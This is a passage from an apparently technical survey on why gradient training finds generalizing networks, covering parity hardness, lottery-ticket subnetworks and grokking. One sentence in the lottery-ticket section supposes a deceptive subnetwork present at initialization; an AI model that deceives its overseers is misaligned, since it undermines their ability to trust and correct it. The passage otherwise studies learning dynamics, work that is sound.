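Gradient descent can still succeed in wide networks. The paper cites a theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues about two-layer linear networks trained with a small step size from very small, normally distributed initial weights. The theorem assumes the restricted isometry property, which means that the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Under these conditions, the generalization loss is close to zero after a suitable number of steps, and the probability that this fails shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider.

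Experiments with two-layer networks showed the same pattern. The task was to recover a rank-one 5 × 5 matrix from 15 measurements. As width increased, Guess and Check's performance fell to chance, while gradient descent generalized well at every width in linear and tanh networks. Gradient descent did less well with leaky ReLU, an activation the theorem does not cover.

The second theorem shows that greater depth can make Guess and Check generalize. It assumes a linear network, a target of rank one and size 1, and measurements with the restricted isometry property. The weights are normally distributed and rescaled so that their product also has size 1. Among random networks that fit the measurements to within a small error, the share whose generalization loss exceeds a constant times that error is at most of order 1/d, where d is the depth.

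This happens because each random matrix stretches some directions more than others. After many multiplications, the most stretched direction dominates, and the product is nearly rank one. The prior therefore already favours the right kind of answer for a rank-one target. The theorem does not cover targets of higher rank, for which a strong preference for rank one would be wrong.

The two methods start from different distributions, which weakens the width result as evidence for a large amplification ratio. The gradient descent theorem requires the initial variance to shrink at least as fast as k^(−27/2), while the Guess and Check theorem keeps it fixed apart from the standard scaling. If typical weights were extremely small, sampling would strongly favour networks that fit the data with the smallest possible weights, as it favoured the high-gain path in the toy example. In a two-layer linear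 network, small weights favour low-rank matrices, so Guess and Check might also generalize well from gradient descent's starting distribution. The Guess and Check theorem also leaves open whether sampling would improve if the training cutoff became stricter as width increased.

### Targets that gradients cannot find

Gradient descent can amplify a weak signal only if the gradient points at least slightly towards the solution. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained ReLU networks to compute the parity of a randomly chosen subset of d bits, with d/2 bits in the subset on average. The networks had 10d hidden neurons, more than enough to compute any such parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d increased, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than guessing within a reasonable training time.

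To explain the failure, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked how much the gradient at a given setting of the weights depends on which parity is the target. They proved that its variance across the possible targets is at most

G²/2^d

where G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. At d = 30 this is less than a billionth of G². The 2^d parities are all uncorrelated with one another, and no single quantity can correlate strongly with more than a few of them. The gradient is therefore almost the same for every target and can't guide the weights towards the right one. A larger network does not help unless it makes G exponentially larger.

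That bound is an average over all parities, so it leaves open whether some particular parity is easy to learn. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that any fixed parity of sufficiently many bits is hard for a ReLU network with one hidden layer to learn. They assumed normally distributed starting weights, a loss that rewards correlation with the label, and gradient descent with added random noise. A network with one more neuron than the parity has bits can compute it exactly. Yet the trained network's correlation with the label stays exponentially small unless the number of steps or some other quantity is exponentially large, because the weights do little more than a random walk.

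The constants in this theorem are large, so with 10,000 inputs, 10,000 neurons, initial weights of standard deviation 0.01 and a million steps, the theorem applies only to parities of about 1,800 bits or more. The experiments by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that, in practice, parities become difficult to learn at far fewer bits.

For these targets the amplification ratio can be far below 1. Given enough examples, nearly all random networks that fit them would compute something close to the parity, so an idealized Guess and Check would find it after an astronomical number of draws. Gradient descent started from the same distribution either fails to fit the examples or fits them with some other function, so the parity remains rare among trained networks.

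The starting distribution can reverse this result. In *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024), SGD perfectly learned parities of all but a few input bits in a two-layer ReLU network with starting weights of +1 or −1. With normally distributed starting weights, gradient descent with limited precision provably fails to learn them when the loss rewards correlation. A possible reason, suggested by Shoshani and Shamir's analysis, is that a neuron whose weights all have the same magnitude computes a majority vote up to sign changes, which can correlate noticeably even with the parity of all the bits. With normally distributed weights, that correlation is usually exponentially small.

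*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves a more artificial exception, in which SGD with small batches can learn parities efficiently from a specially constructed initialization that does not depend on the target parity. Impossibility results therefore apply to a combination of training method and starting distribution. Many of them concern algorithms that receive only approximate averages over the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that extending such a result to a real training algorithm also requires proving that approximate averages are enough to reproduce the algorithm's path.

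Similar limits apply to other targets that look random. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) bounds the signal in the gradient for families of functions whose values are almost independent from one input to another. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) proves lower bounds on what noisy gradient descent needs to predict the Möbius function, from number theory, even slightly better than chance. This function is 0 for whole numbers divisible by a square larger than 1, and otherwise +1 or −1 depending on whether the number of prime factors is even or odd. The lower bounds apply to gradients averaged over the data, so they don't cover SGD that uses one example at a time.

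## Lottery tickets: subnetworks already present at initialization

Gradient training can build the right circuit from only a slight initial bias towards it. The lottery ticket hypothesis proposes a larger head start, in which a big random network contains a small subnetwork whose starting weights suit the task well enough that it could learn the task alone. If training mostly strengthens such subnetworks, it could still usually produce a circuit that is very unlikely in any one part of the network, because a big network has many places where that circuit could start.

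### Pruning, resetting and retraining

Pruning a network means deleting some of its weights by fixing them at zero. Engineers have long been able to prune about 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, but the small networks that remain usually learn badly from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that they can learn well from their old ones. Their method is called iterative magnitude pruning:

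1. Draw random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the weights that ended up smallest in size, typically 20% of those still left.
4. Reset every surviving weight to its saved starting value.
5. Train the smaller network, and repeat from step 3.

About 21% of the weights remain after seven rounds of pruning, and 3.5% after fifteen. A subnetwork is a winning ticket if, when trained alone from its original starting weights, it matches the full network's test accuracy without needing more training steps.

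On MNIST, Frankle and Carbin pruned a fully connected network with 266,000 weights. With 21% of the weights left, the subnetwork reached its lowest loss on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network. With 3.6% left, or about 9,600 weights, it performed as well as the full network. Three small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 stayed above their original accuracy until about 2% of the weights were left.

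As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new random values for the surviving weights. The more weights they had pruned, the more slowly these networks learned. On MNIST, accuracy began to fall with 21% of the weights left, compared with 2.9% for the original starting values. The pattern of connections therefore can't explain the whole result. But the control doesn't show that the starting values are good in themselves, because the procedure chose the connections by training from those values, and new values break the match between the two. The winning weights also moved further during training than the other weights did, so they didn't start out close to their final values.

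### Larger networks have to train a little first

The method failed on VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights, when Frankle and Carbin used the standard learning rate (step size). The subnetworks it found did no better than ones with redrawn weights. The method worked when they raised the learning rate gradually from zero at the start of training.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, connected such failures with the randomness of SGD. They made two copies of a network and trained them with different random batches and image distortions. Then they mixed the two sets of trained weights, W₁ and W₂, in varying proportions α and measured the error E of each mixture:

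barrier = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½(E(W₁) + E(W₂))

A network is stable if the barrier is below 2 percentage points, which means that both copies ended in the same low-loss region, with a straight path between them. Only the small MNIST network was stable at initialization. For the others, the error of some mixtures rose to the level of random guessing. All of them became stable after some training:

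| Network | Data set | Full network stable from | Pruned subnetwork stable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | initialization | initialization |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | step 500 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | epoch 5 |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | epoch 6 |

At these high levels of pruning, subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable. For the four larger networks, Frankle and colleagues therefore reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values. A ResNet-20 pruned to 16.8% of its weights was 3.2 points less accurate than the full network, and no better than a randomly pruned one, when they reset its weights to initialization. It matched the full network when they reset the weights to step 500 of 63,000 instead. *Random Initialization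 of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) notes that researchers also found tickets in transformers by resetting to a later step.

After 500 steps at 128 images per step, the network has processed 64,000 images, more than the entire CIFAR-10 training set. Its weights are no longer random, and Frankle and colleagues stop using the term "winning tickets" for subnetworks that start from these weights.

In these larger networks, the low-loss region that training reaches depends on both the starting weights and the order of the batches, so a given start belongs to each basin of attraction only with some probability. The two copies may still compute much the same function, since a barrier can arise just because neurons have taken on different roles.

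### Subnetworks that work without any training

A stronger version of the hypothesis holds that some subnetworks of a random network already perform the task. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman et al., 2019) searches for them with an algorithm called edge-popup, which keeps the weights fixed and gives each one a score. The network uses only the weights with the highest scores in each layer. SGD adjusts the scores, raising a weight's score if its contribution would move the next neuron's input in the direction that lowers the loss. This also applies to weights outside the current subnetwork, so they can enter it later.

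On ImageNet, Ramanujan and colleagues kept 30% of the weights of a random Wide ResNet-50. The subnetwork had 20.6 million weights and reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a fully trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million. Training all the weights of the Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%. Within each layer, the subnetwork's weights all had the same magnitude and differed only in their random signs. With normally distributed weights, the subnetwork reached 68%.

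The number of subnetworks makes their existence less surprising. Each of N weights can stay or go, so there are 2^N subnetworks. If each one works with probability q, independently of the others, the probability that none works is

(1 − q)^(2^N) ≈ e^(−q · 2^N)

A network with 1,000 weights has about 10^301 subnetworks. Even if the probability q that a given subnetwork works is only 10^-290, we should expect about 10^11 working subnetworks, and the probability that there are none is practically zero.

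But subnetworks overlap, so a large expected number of working subnetworks doesn't prove that one is likely to exist. Suppose a subnetwork works if and only if it includes one particular weight and that weight's value falls in a range with a probability of one in a billion. The expected number of working subnetworks is still about 5 × 10^291, yet only one random network in a billion contains any.

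Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the first proof that a sufficiently wide random ReLU network, twice as deep as a target network, almost certainly contains a subnetwork that approximates the target. The required width is polynomial in the target's size and the inverse of the permitted error. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, showed that the random network need only be wider than the target by a logarithmic factor.

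The improvement comes from adding up random weights instead of looking for a single good one. Suppose we want to match a target weight of 0.3 to within 0.01, using random numbers between −1 and 1. Each number has a 1% chance of being close enough, so we need about 460 for a 99% chance of finding one. If we can add numbers together, 15 of them give 32,768 possible subsets, and on average about 160 of these have a sum within 0.01 of the target. Each extra number doubles the count of subsets, so halving the permitted error takes only about one more number. The subsets overlap, but Lueker proved that a logarithmic number of draws is still enough with high probability. In the network, the random numbers belong to parallel paths through an extra layer, and pruning selects which paths to add.

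For target networks of width d and depth l, Pensia and colleagues proved that a random network of depth 2l and width of order

d log(dl / min(ε, δ))

contains, with probability at least 1 − δ, a subnetwork within ε of every such target whose weight matrices don't enlarge their inputs. They also proved that for two-layer networks a logarithmic factor is necessary. Small experiments in *Double-Scoring* (2026), which introduces another method for extracting these subnetworks, were broadly consistent with the logarithmic rule.

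### Why existence does not imply selection

The theorem covers every target at once, so a random network that contains a subnetwork approximating f also contains one approximating −f, which gives every input the opposite label. We therefore can't predict which function training will produce just from the existence of a subnetwork. Likewise, a deceptive subnetwork could exist at initialization even if training had no tendency to strengthen it.

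Training can miss a subnetwork that exists at initialization, as it does with parity. A small ReLU network can compute any given parity, so a somewhat larger random network almost certainly contains a subnetwork that approximates it. Yet Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' networks failed to learn random parities.

Finding a good subnetwork is itself a form of learning. Choosing which 30% of 69 million weights to keep takes about 61 million bits, and edge-popup uses the training labels to make this choice. Malach and colleagues point out that, under standard hardness assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find the best subnetwork, because such an algorithm could also solve the hard problem of fitting two-layer networks.

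Malach and colleagues compared two kinds of pruning. Deleting whole neurons from a random two-layer network doesn't change what the remaining neurons compute. They proved that this is about as powerful as freezing the random hidden layer and training only the output weights. Such models cannot efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron when the input has many dimensions. Deleting individual weights can produce an efficient approximation because it changes what the neurons compute, so the pruning itself creates the useful neurons. In the full network, the same neurons receive many other inputs and may have almost no correlation with the task, so gradient descent may do little to strengthen them.

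Iterative magnitude pruning also depends on information from training, since it keeps the weights that are large after the full network is trained. Frankle and Carbin suggested that SGD "seeks out and trains" a well-initialized subnetwork, but presented this as an untested conjecture, separate from the hypothesis that winning tickets exist. According to *Find A Winning Sign* (2025), later work found that a ticket wins only if it starts in the same basin as the solution used to choose its connections. Retraining may therefore largely recover a solution the full network had already found.

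None of these experiments measured an amplification ratio. Redrawing a ticket's weights compares two starting points for training, but does not show what random sampling would find.

### Directions of change instead of finished circuits

The essay *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* doubts that today's networks contain, for example, a dog-recognizing circuit at initialization. It proposes that the tickets lie in the network's tangent space, the set of functions that small changes to the weights can add to the output. For starting weights θ₀ and small changes Δ,

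f(x, θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Σ Δ_i ∂f(x, θ₀)/∂θ_i

Each derivative is a function of the input x, fixed by the starting weights. On this account, training chooses how much of each function, Δ_i, to add to a sum. The sum can recognize dogs even if none of the functions does so on its own. For example, if a million of these functions are uncorrelated with one another and each has a correlation of 0.001 with the target, their squared correlations with the target add up to 1, so the best weighted sum matches the target perfectly.

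The approximation holds only while the weights stay close to their starting values. It therefore leaves out feature learning, which made networks far more accurate on the staircase functions that Göring, London and colleagues studied.

Two recent results describe starting advantages that are less than a finished circuit but more than a direction of change. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied artificial logical tasks in which they could read off the code that a trained network uses for each feature. Winning tickets corresponded to places in the network that were already close to these codes at initialization and where features interfered little with each other. Measures based on this closeness often found tickets better than established weight-based methods.

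*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of wave patterns of different frequencies, and one frequency comes to dominate during training. The paper proves, for a simplified model of training, that the initial mixture determines which one. The wave patterns are therefore lottery tickets, but they are already active inside the neuron, so no pruning is needed to reveal them. Random initialization favours no frequency over another, so a particular frequency can dominate one neuron without becoming more common across many runs.

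### Criticism of the lottery analogy

Many explanations of why large networks train well compare adding neurons to buying more lottery tickets. *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* (Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner, 2026) criticizes this analogy but doesn't dispute the experimental finding that trainable subnetworks exist. In a lottery, one winning ticket is enough, and the other tickets don't affect it. Martinelli and colleagues tested whether this is true of subnetworks.

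One study trained networks with four hidden neurons to imitate a fixed network of the same size. It then placed the starting weights from successful runs inside larger networks and gave the additional neurons random weights. With just one extra neuron, only about 65% of runs succeeded, although each network contained a subnetwork that had succeeded alone. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the study restored some of the pruned connections around a winning ticket, with new weights chosen to oppose the ticket's first gradient step. This also lowered accuracy.

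All the weights share one output and one error, so a subnetwork can succeed inside a larger network only if the remaining weights settle at values that do not disturb it. Pruning experiments meet this condition automatically because they delete weights that ended up small in training. Since success also depends on the other weights, a subnetwork's starting weights do not have a fixed chance of success that we can multiply over all the subnetworks.

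Martinelli and colleagues also tested the predicted benefit of width. If a four-neuron network fails with probability p₀ and subnetworks are independent, a network with m hidden neurons should fail with probability at most

p₀^C(m,4)

where C(m,4) is the number of ways to choose four neurons out of m. With p₀ = 0.5 and eight neurons, there are 70 choices, so fewer than one run in 10^21 should fail. In the experiments, wider networks did fail less often, but failures declined far more slowly than the formula predicts. Two less extreme ways of counting, one of which treats only subnetworks with no neurons in common as independent, came closer and bracketed the results.

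Their preferred explanation is that additional neurons open routes out of bad minima. Suppose a small network is stuck at a local minimum. We can replace one of its neurons with two copies and divide the original output weight between them. The wider network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero, but the copies can now move apart. Moving them apart in some directions usually lowers the loss, so the minimum has typically become a saddle. In one example, a three-neuron network stopped improving at an error of about 10^-4. When Martinelli and colleagues split one neuron before training, the wider network slowed down near the same point, but then the copies separated and the network learned the target.

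Bad minima also become rarer relative to good ones as width increases. Saddles and perfect solutions both multiply rapidly, but once a network has roughly 1.5 times as many neurons as the task requires, families of perfect solutions outnumber the families of saddles that come from smaller networks.

This explanation addresses whether training reaches a low loss, but not which of the functions that fit the data it finds. Martinelli and colleagues don't address generalization. The number of solution families also doesn't measure their volume or the size of their basins of attraction, so it gives neither P_B nor P_OPT. The benefit of extra neurons can also be small. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) found in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* that making a two-layer model wider than its target only modestly sped up its escape from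 a plateau of poor generalization.

Martinelli and colleagues allow that the lottery picture may work in special cases, such as shallow or linear networks, where individual units learn almost independently. They discuss Pinson (2026), which replaces the lottery with a race in which neurons start with very small weights and compete to learn a feature first. The tickets in this account are single neurons, so their number grows only in proportion to width.

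### Why tickets train well, and how far they scale

It is still unclear why some sparse networks train so well. *Iterative Magnitude Pruning Reduces Weight-Space Coupling* reports that in several image classifiers, pruning made the effects of different weights on the output less dependent on one another. Smaller unpruned networks did not show the same reduction, so having fewer weights probably doesn't fully explain it. As the dependence fell, Adam's updates became more like those of natural gradient descent, which corrects for such dependence, but SGD's updates did not.

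Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, repeated the ticket experiments with networks that learn a probability distribution for each weight, and found that some models depended more on the starting values, relative to the connections, than others. *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (2025) notes that almost no theory explains why networks can be made so much smaller, or by how much.

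Lottery tickets have not become a practical way to train large models with less compute. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) accepts that trainable subnetworks exist in a broad range of networks, but says efforts to find them in advance have made limited progress. It reports that Frankle no longer recommends the subject, and quotes him as saying, "I just don't think its the most interesting problem out there."

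Recent work on large language models has looked for subnetworks after pretraining instead of at random initialization. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, changes only a small part of a pretrained model's weights. Training that part alone produces almost the same final model. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found that when the rewards come from automatically checkable answers, training a randomly chosen subset of weights also works if the subset is large enough. Many subsets can therefore carry the necessary changes, and the model can learn through them because of pretraining, not a lucky random draw.

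## Grokking: why the general solution arrives late

In Peleg and Hein's experiments, SGD kept improving networks that already classified every training image correctly. In grokking, the extreme case, the network fits its training data early, does little better than chance on new questions for a long time, and then learns to answer nearly all of them. A single run reaches a memorizing solution and then a general one, so we can ask whether the general one took longer because it is rarer.

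*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the effect in small transformers that learned to fill in arithmetic tables. One task was division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and returns to 0 after 96, like the hours on a clock. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about order or size. After training on half the table, the network answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing before 100,000 steps, and took almost a million to get nearly all the other questions right.

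The network took longer to generalize when it had less training data. When it trained on 25 to 30% of a table of ways to combine two reorderings of five objects, cutting the training data by 1% raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. With weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other changes to training. Weight decay was not essential, however, because the division run generalized without it. For a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalize within the allotted steps, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

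### The circuit for modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers a and b modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The finished network adds by rotating around a circle:

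1. It turns a and b into the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores each angle as a sine and a cosine.
2. It combines them with trigonometric identities, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 only if c is the right answer.
4. It adds up these values over several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

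The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. With all five weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6. The loss rose significantly when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five from the network's outputs, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five.

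They then measured the loss at earlier stages of training, once with only the five key frequencies and once without them.

| Epochs | Loss with only the key frequencies | Training loss without the key frequencies | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | begins to fall | rises | stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

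In the first stage, the network memorizes the training data. In the second, it increasingly uses the rotation circuit to answer the training questions, although its test accuracy hardly changes. Test accuracy jumps in the third stage, when weight decay removes the remaining memorized parts. The circuit therefore grew gradually through most of the plateau in test accuracy, much as the relevant weights did in Barak and colleagues' parity experiments.

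*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive measures like these from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues had to know the final frequencies before they could track them, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

### Why training abandons a solution that already fits

A network that has memorized its data has almost no training loss left to remove, so something else has to favour the general circuit. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that weight decay does. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

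total loss = cross-entropy loss + (α/2)‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the weight norm, the length of the vector of all the weights, and α sets the strength of the decay. Cross-entropy falls as the network scores the right answer higher, which usually takes larger weights, but larger weights increase the penalty. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with a small norm. When two circuits both fit the data, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

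Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit has to store each new example, while a general circuit already handles it. Suppose that, for the same scores, the general circuit always needs a squared norm of 100, while the memorizing circuit needs 0.05 per example. With 8,000 examples, the memorizing circuit needs 400, so its penalty is four times as large. With 1,000 examples, it needs only 50 and is more efficient. The two are equal at 2,000 examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size.

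The delay depends on learning speed as well as efficiency. Varma and colleagues built a simple simulation in which two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorizing, competed to determine the output. Grokking appeared when the general table was more efficient but slower to learn. Test loss never fell when they made the general table less efficient, and it fell immediately when both tables learned at the same speed.

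The theory also predicted that a network that has already generalized should lose its general solution if training continues on a subset smaller than the critical size, because memorizing then incurs a smaller weight-decay penalty. Nobody had reported this effect, which Varma and colleagues called ungrokking. They tested the prediction by training networks on the full table for addition modulo 113 until they answered everything correctly, then continuing on part of it. When that part was smaller than a sharp threshold, test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicted, since α multiplies both circuits' penalties equally.

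Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six settled at middling test accuracy, including one at 83%.

Ungrokking is strong evidence that generality alone does not make the general circuit dominate. The networks began the second stage with a solution that fitted every remaining example, and training still moved them away from it.

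The theory is incomplete because it relies on weight decay, and Power and colleagues' division run grokked without it. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without regularization, meaning weight decay or another method that discourages complicated solutions. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may itself favor efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is slower and harder to produce.

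### How much weight space the general solution fills

Efficiency concerns the size of the weights, but the sampling posterior depends on how much of weight space a solution fills. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) estimated this volume directly in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, with the molecular-simulation form of the Wang-Landau method. They used a one-layer transformer and three operations modulo 67, with half of each operation's table as training data. The estimate for addition alone took about 6,000 GPU-hours.

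For x + y and x² + y, which both show grokking, most of the volume at low training loss belonged to networks that generalize well. Until late in the run, networks trained with AdamW had far lower test accuracy than typical networks with the same training loss. For x³ + xy² + y, which the trained networks never learned, typical networks with low training loss did not generalize either.

A table modulo 67 has 4,489 entries. Once the training data fixes half of them, about 10^4,098 functions could fill in the rest, and only one is entirely correct. If all these functions were equally likely, a network that fits the training half would almost certainly perform at chance on the other half. But networks close to the correct function filled most of the low-loss volume in weight space.

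An earlier theory compared grokking to a phase change such as freezing, in which a system has to pass through a barrier of unlikely states before it reaches a stable one. Zhang and colleagues also looked for such a barrier, which would appear as a shortage of low-loss networks with intermediate test accuracy, and found none. They instead compare grokking to glass, which forms when a liquid cools so fast that its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement and only slowly settle into a more stable one. On this account, training lowers the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck in an uncommon memorizing state, and grokking is its slow move to the common solution.

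Two features of general solutions may explain their large volume. Like other simple functions, they may leave many weights free to vary, and they may also need less precise weights. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) simplified networks' weights as far as possible without changing the training loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result. The compressed size rose while the networks memorized and fell as they generalized. Networks trained without regularization never generalized, and their compressed size stayed high.

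The volume estimate is not an estimate of P_B because it does not use the initialization distribution. Zhang and colleagues treated all weights within set limits as equally likely, and chose each layer's limits to cover the values that training normally reaches. Weights drawn this way are typically about 58% as large as the limit, whereas an initialization distribution usually concentrates them much closer to zero.

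They made a second estimate with the weight norm fixed at 30, where training generalizes with almost no delay. Typical networks were still more accurate than trained ones, but only slightly. This restriction excluded the worst memorizing networks. The general solution's advantage therefore holds under both ways of measuring volume, but the size of that advantage depends heavily on which weights we include.

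Which solution has more volume may also depend on the amount of training data. Efficient circuits probably tend to have more volume, since they use less of the available norm. If so, memorizing networks should have more volume than generalizing ones when the training set is smaller than Varma and colleagues' critical size. Zhang and colleagues measured volume only with half the table as training data, so their results do not test this.

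### Shaking a network out of memorization

If general solutions are so common, why does training take so long to find one? In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked a network's weights during training on (x² + y) modulo 67. The distance an average layer moved over 20 epochs fell from about 1 to about 0.01 in the first 100 epochs, and was near 0.0001 by the end of training. After the network had memorized the data, its path through weight space was almost straight, and copies given slightly different random nudges stayed close together.

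They then borrowed a method from simulations of glass, where swapping particles helps a stuck material rearrange. Whenever a layer's path became nearly straight, they swapped the values of random pairs of weights in that layer, about one pair for every hundred weights. They undid any swap that raised the training loss above its value at the start of training. Adam with swaps generalized after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW. Adding fairly large random noise to the weights gave a similar speed-up.

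We would expect this if general solutions fill most of the low-loss space, since random disturbances tend to move a network towards common states. But a simpler possible explanation is that a swap that damages the fit raises the loss, which gives Adam a larger gradient to follow. The speed-up shows that memorizing networks were stuck, but it is weaker evidence about how much of the low-loss space their eventual solution fills.

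The straight path also doesn't quite fit the glass account. It could equally reflect steady growth in one direction, as in Nanda and colleagues' gradually forming circuit. The weights also kept slowing down after the network had generalized, so slow movement is not specific to memorization.

### Other explanations of the delay

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes grokking to the weight norm. Plotted against this norm, training loss is typically L-shaped and test loss U-shaped. A network with a large norm can therefore fit its training data but generalize badly until its norm shrinks to the bottom of the U. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from algorithmic tasks.

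Zhang and colleagues' runs with a fixed norm of 30 confirm that controlling the norm can nearly eliminate the delay. But networks can generalize without a small norm. Zhang and colleagues also designed WanD, an optimizer that adds random motion to training, and its networks generalized on addition with a norm of about 175. WanD took about 2,000 steps to generalize, the same as AdamW, so it closed the gap between fitting the training data and generalizing by fitting the data later. Chan and colleagues' swaps are further evidence that the norm isn't the only cause, because exchanging two weights in a layer doesn't change the norm.

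Another explanation is that useful features develop late. The network first fits the data with features that barely change from their random starting state, and generalizes once it has learned better ones. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analysed a model simple enough to calculate a similar delay. The label is +1 or −1. One input, the core feature, always matches the label but is scaled down by a small factor ε. The other d inputs are random noise. The network's output is

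f = u·v·(core feature) + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

The z's are the noise inputs. By chance, they correlate a little with the labels of the n training examples, so the network can quickly classify many of those examples correctly with the noise weights w. The core feature's contribution, θ = εuv, involves a product of two weights and so grows by compounding. With fewer noise inputs than examples, no weight decay and a small starting value θ₀, the time to reach a given test accuracy is roughly

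(1/(2ερ)) × (ln(1/θ₀) + constant), where ρ = 1 − d/n

For n = 400, d = 360 and ε = 0.01, the first factor is 500. Making θ₀ ten times smaller adds about 1,150 units of time but doesn't change where training ends, so the network still generalizes, but later.

The final solution in this model is the only one that reproduces the training labels exactly, so it is not rare among networks that fit, and random sampling with the same requirement would find it too. When there are more noise inputs than examples, the noise weights alone can reproduce the labels. They then remove the error that drives the core feature's growth, and the network stays at chance on new data. The model groks without weight decay, and too much weight decay prevents it from reaching the target accuracy.

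Limited numerical precision could also slow training. Computers often store numbers to about seven significant digits, so once the right answer's score is about 17 above all the others, rounding can make the loss on that example exactly zero and remove part of the gradient. This could leave a network stuck at a memorizing solution, especially without weight decay to limit its scores. Noise and swaps would help by lowering some scores again, so Chan and colleagues' experiment is consistent with both this explanation and the glass account, neither of which requires the general solution to be rare.

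Several of these causes may act together, in different proportions for different tasks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, so an explanation based on transformer circuits cannot cover every case.

### A sharp boundary in the amount of data

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revived the comparison with phase changes. In physics, a true phase change, unlike a gradual one, gets sharper as the system grows. Bi and colleagues treated the modulus p as the system's size and trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo primes from 53 to 397, with 50 random starts for each combination of prime and amount of data. Late in training, they measured how strongly the network's internal activity was concentrated in its five leading directions, which they took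 as a sign of an organized solution.

The change from diffuse to concentrated activity became sharper as p grew, and it occurred when the training set contained about 39 to 42% of the table. Differences between runs peaked near this boundary, and the peak grew with p in a way that is hard to explain by a gradual change. Bi and colleagues could not tell whether the change is continuous or an abrupt jump between two distinct states, as in freezing. They argue that their results fit a phase change better than a general glassy slowdown.

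The two accounts conflict less than this suggests. Bi and colleagues varied the amount of data and compared the end states of different runs, while Zhang and colleagues held the amount fixed and looked for a barrier between memorizing and generalizing. A small change in the data could alter which solution a run ends with even if no barrier separates the two.

The boundary may also partly reflect how long the runs lasted. Bi and colleagues stopped at 40,000 steps, and networks take longer to generalize when they have less data. Nanda and colleagues' network generalized with only 30% of its table, and some of Varma and colleagues' runs did so with 12 to 16%, after millions of epochs. These networks had a different design, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but some of the runs that Bi and colleagues counted as disorganized might have generalized with more time.

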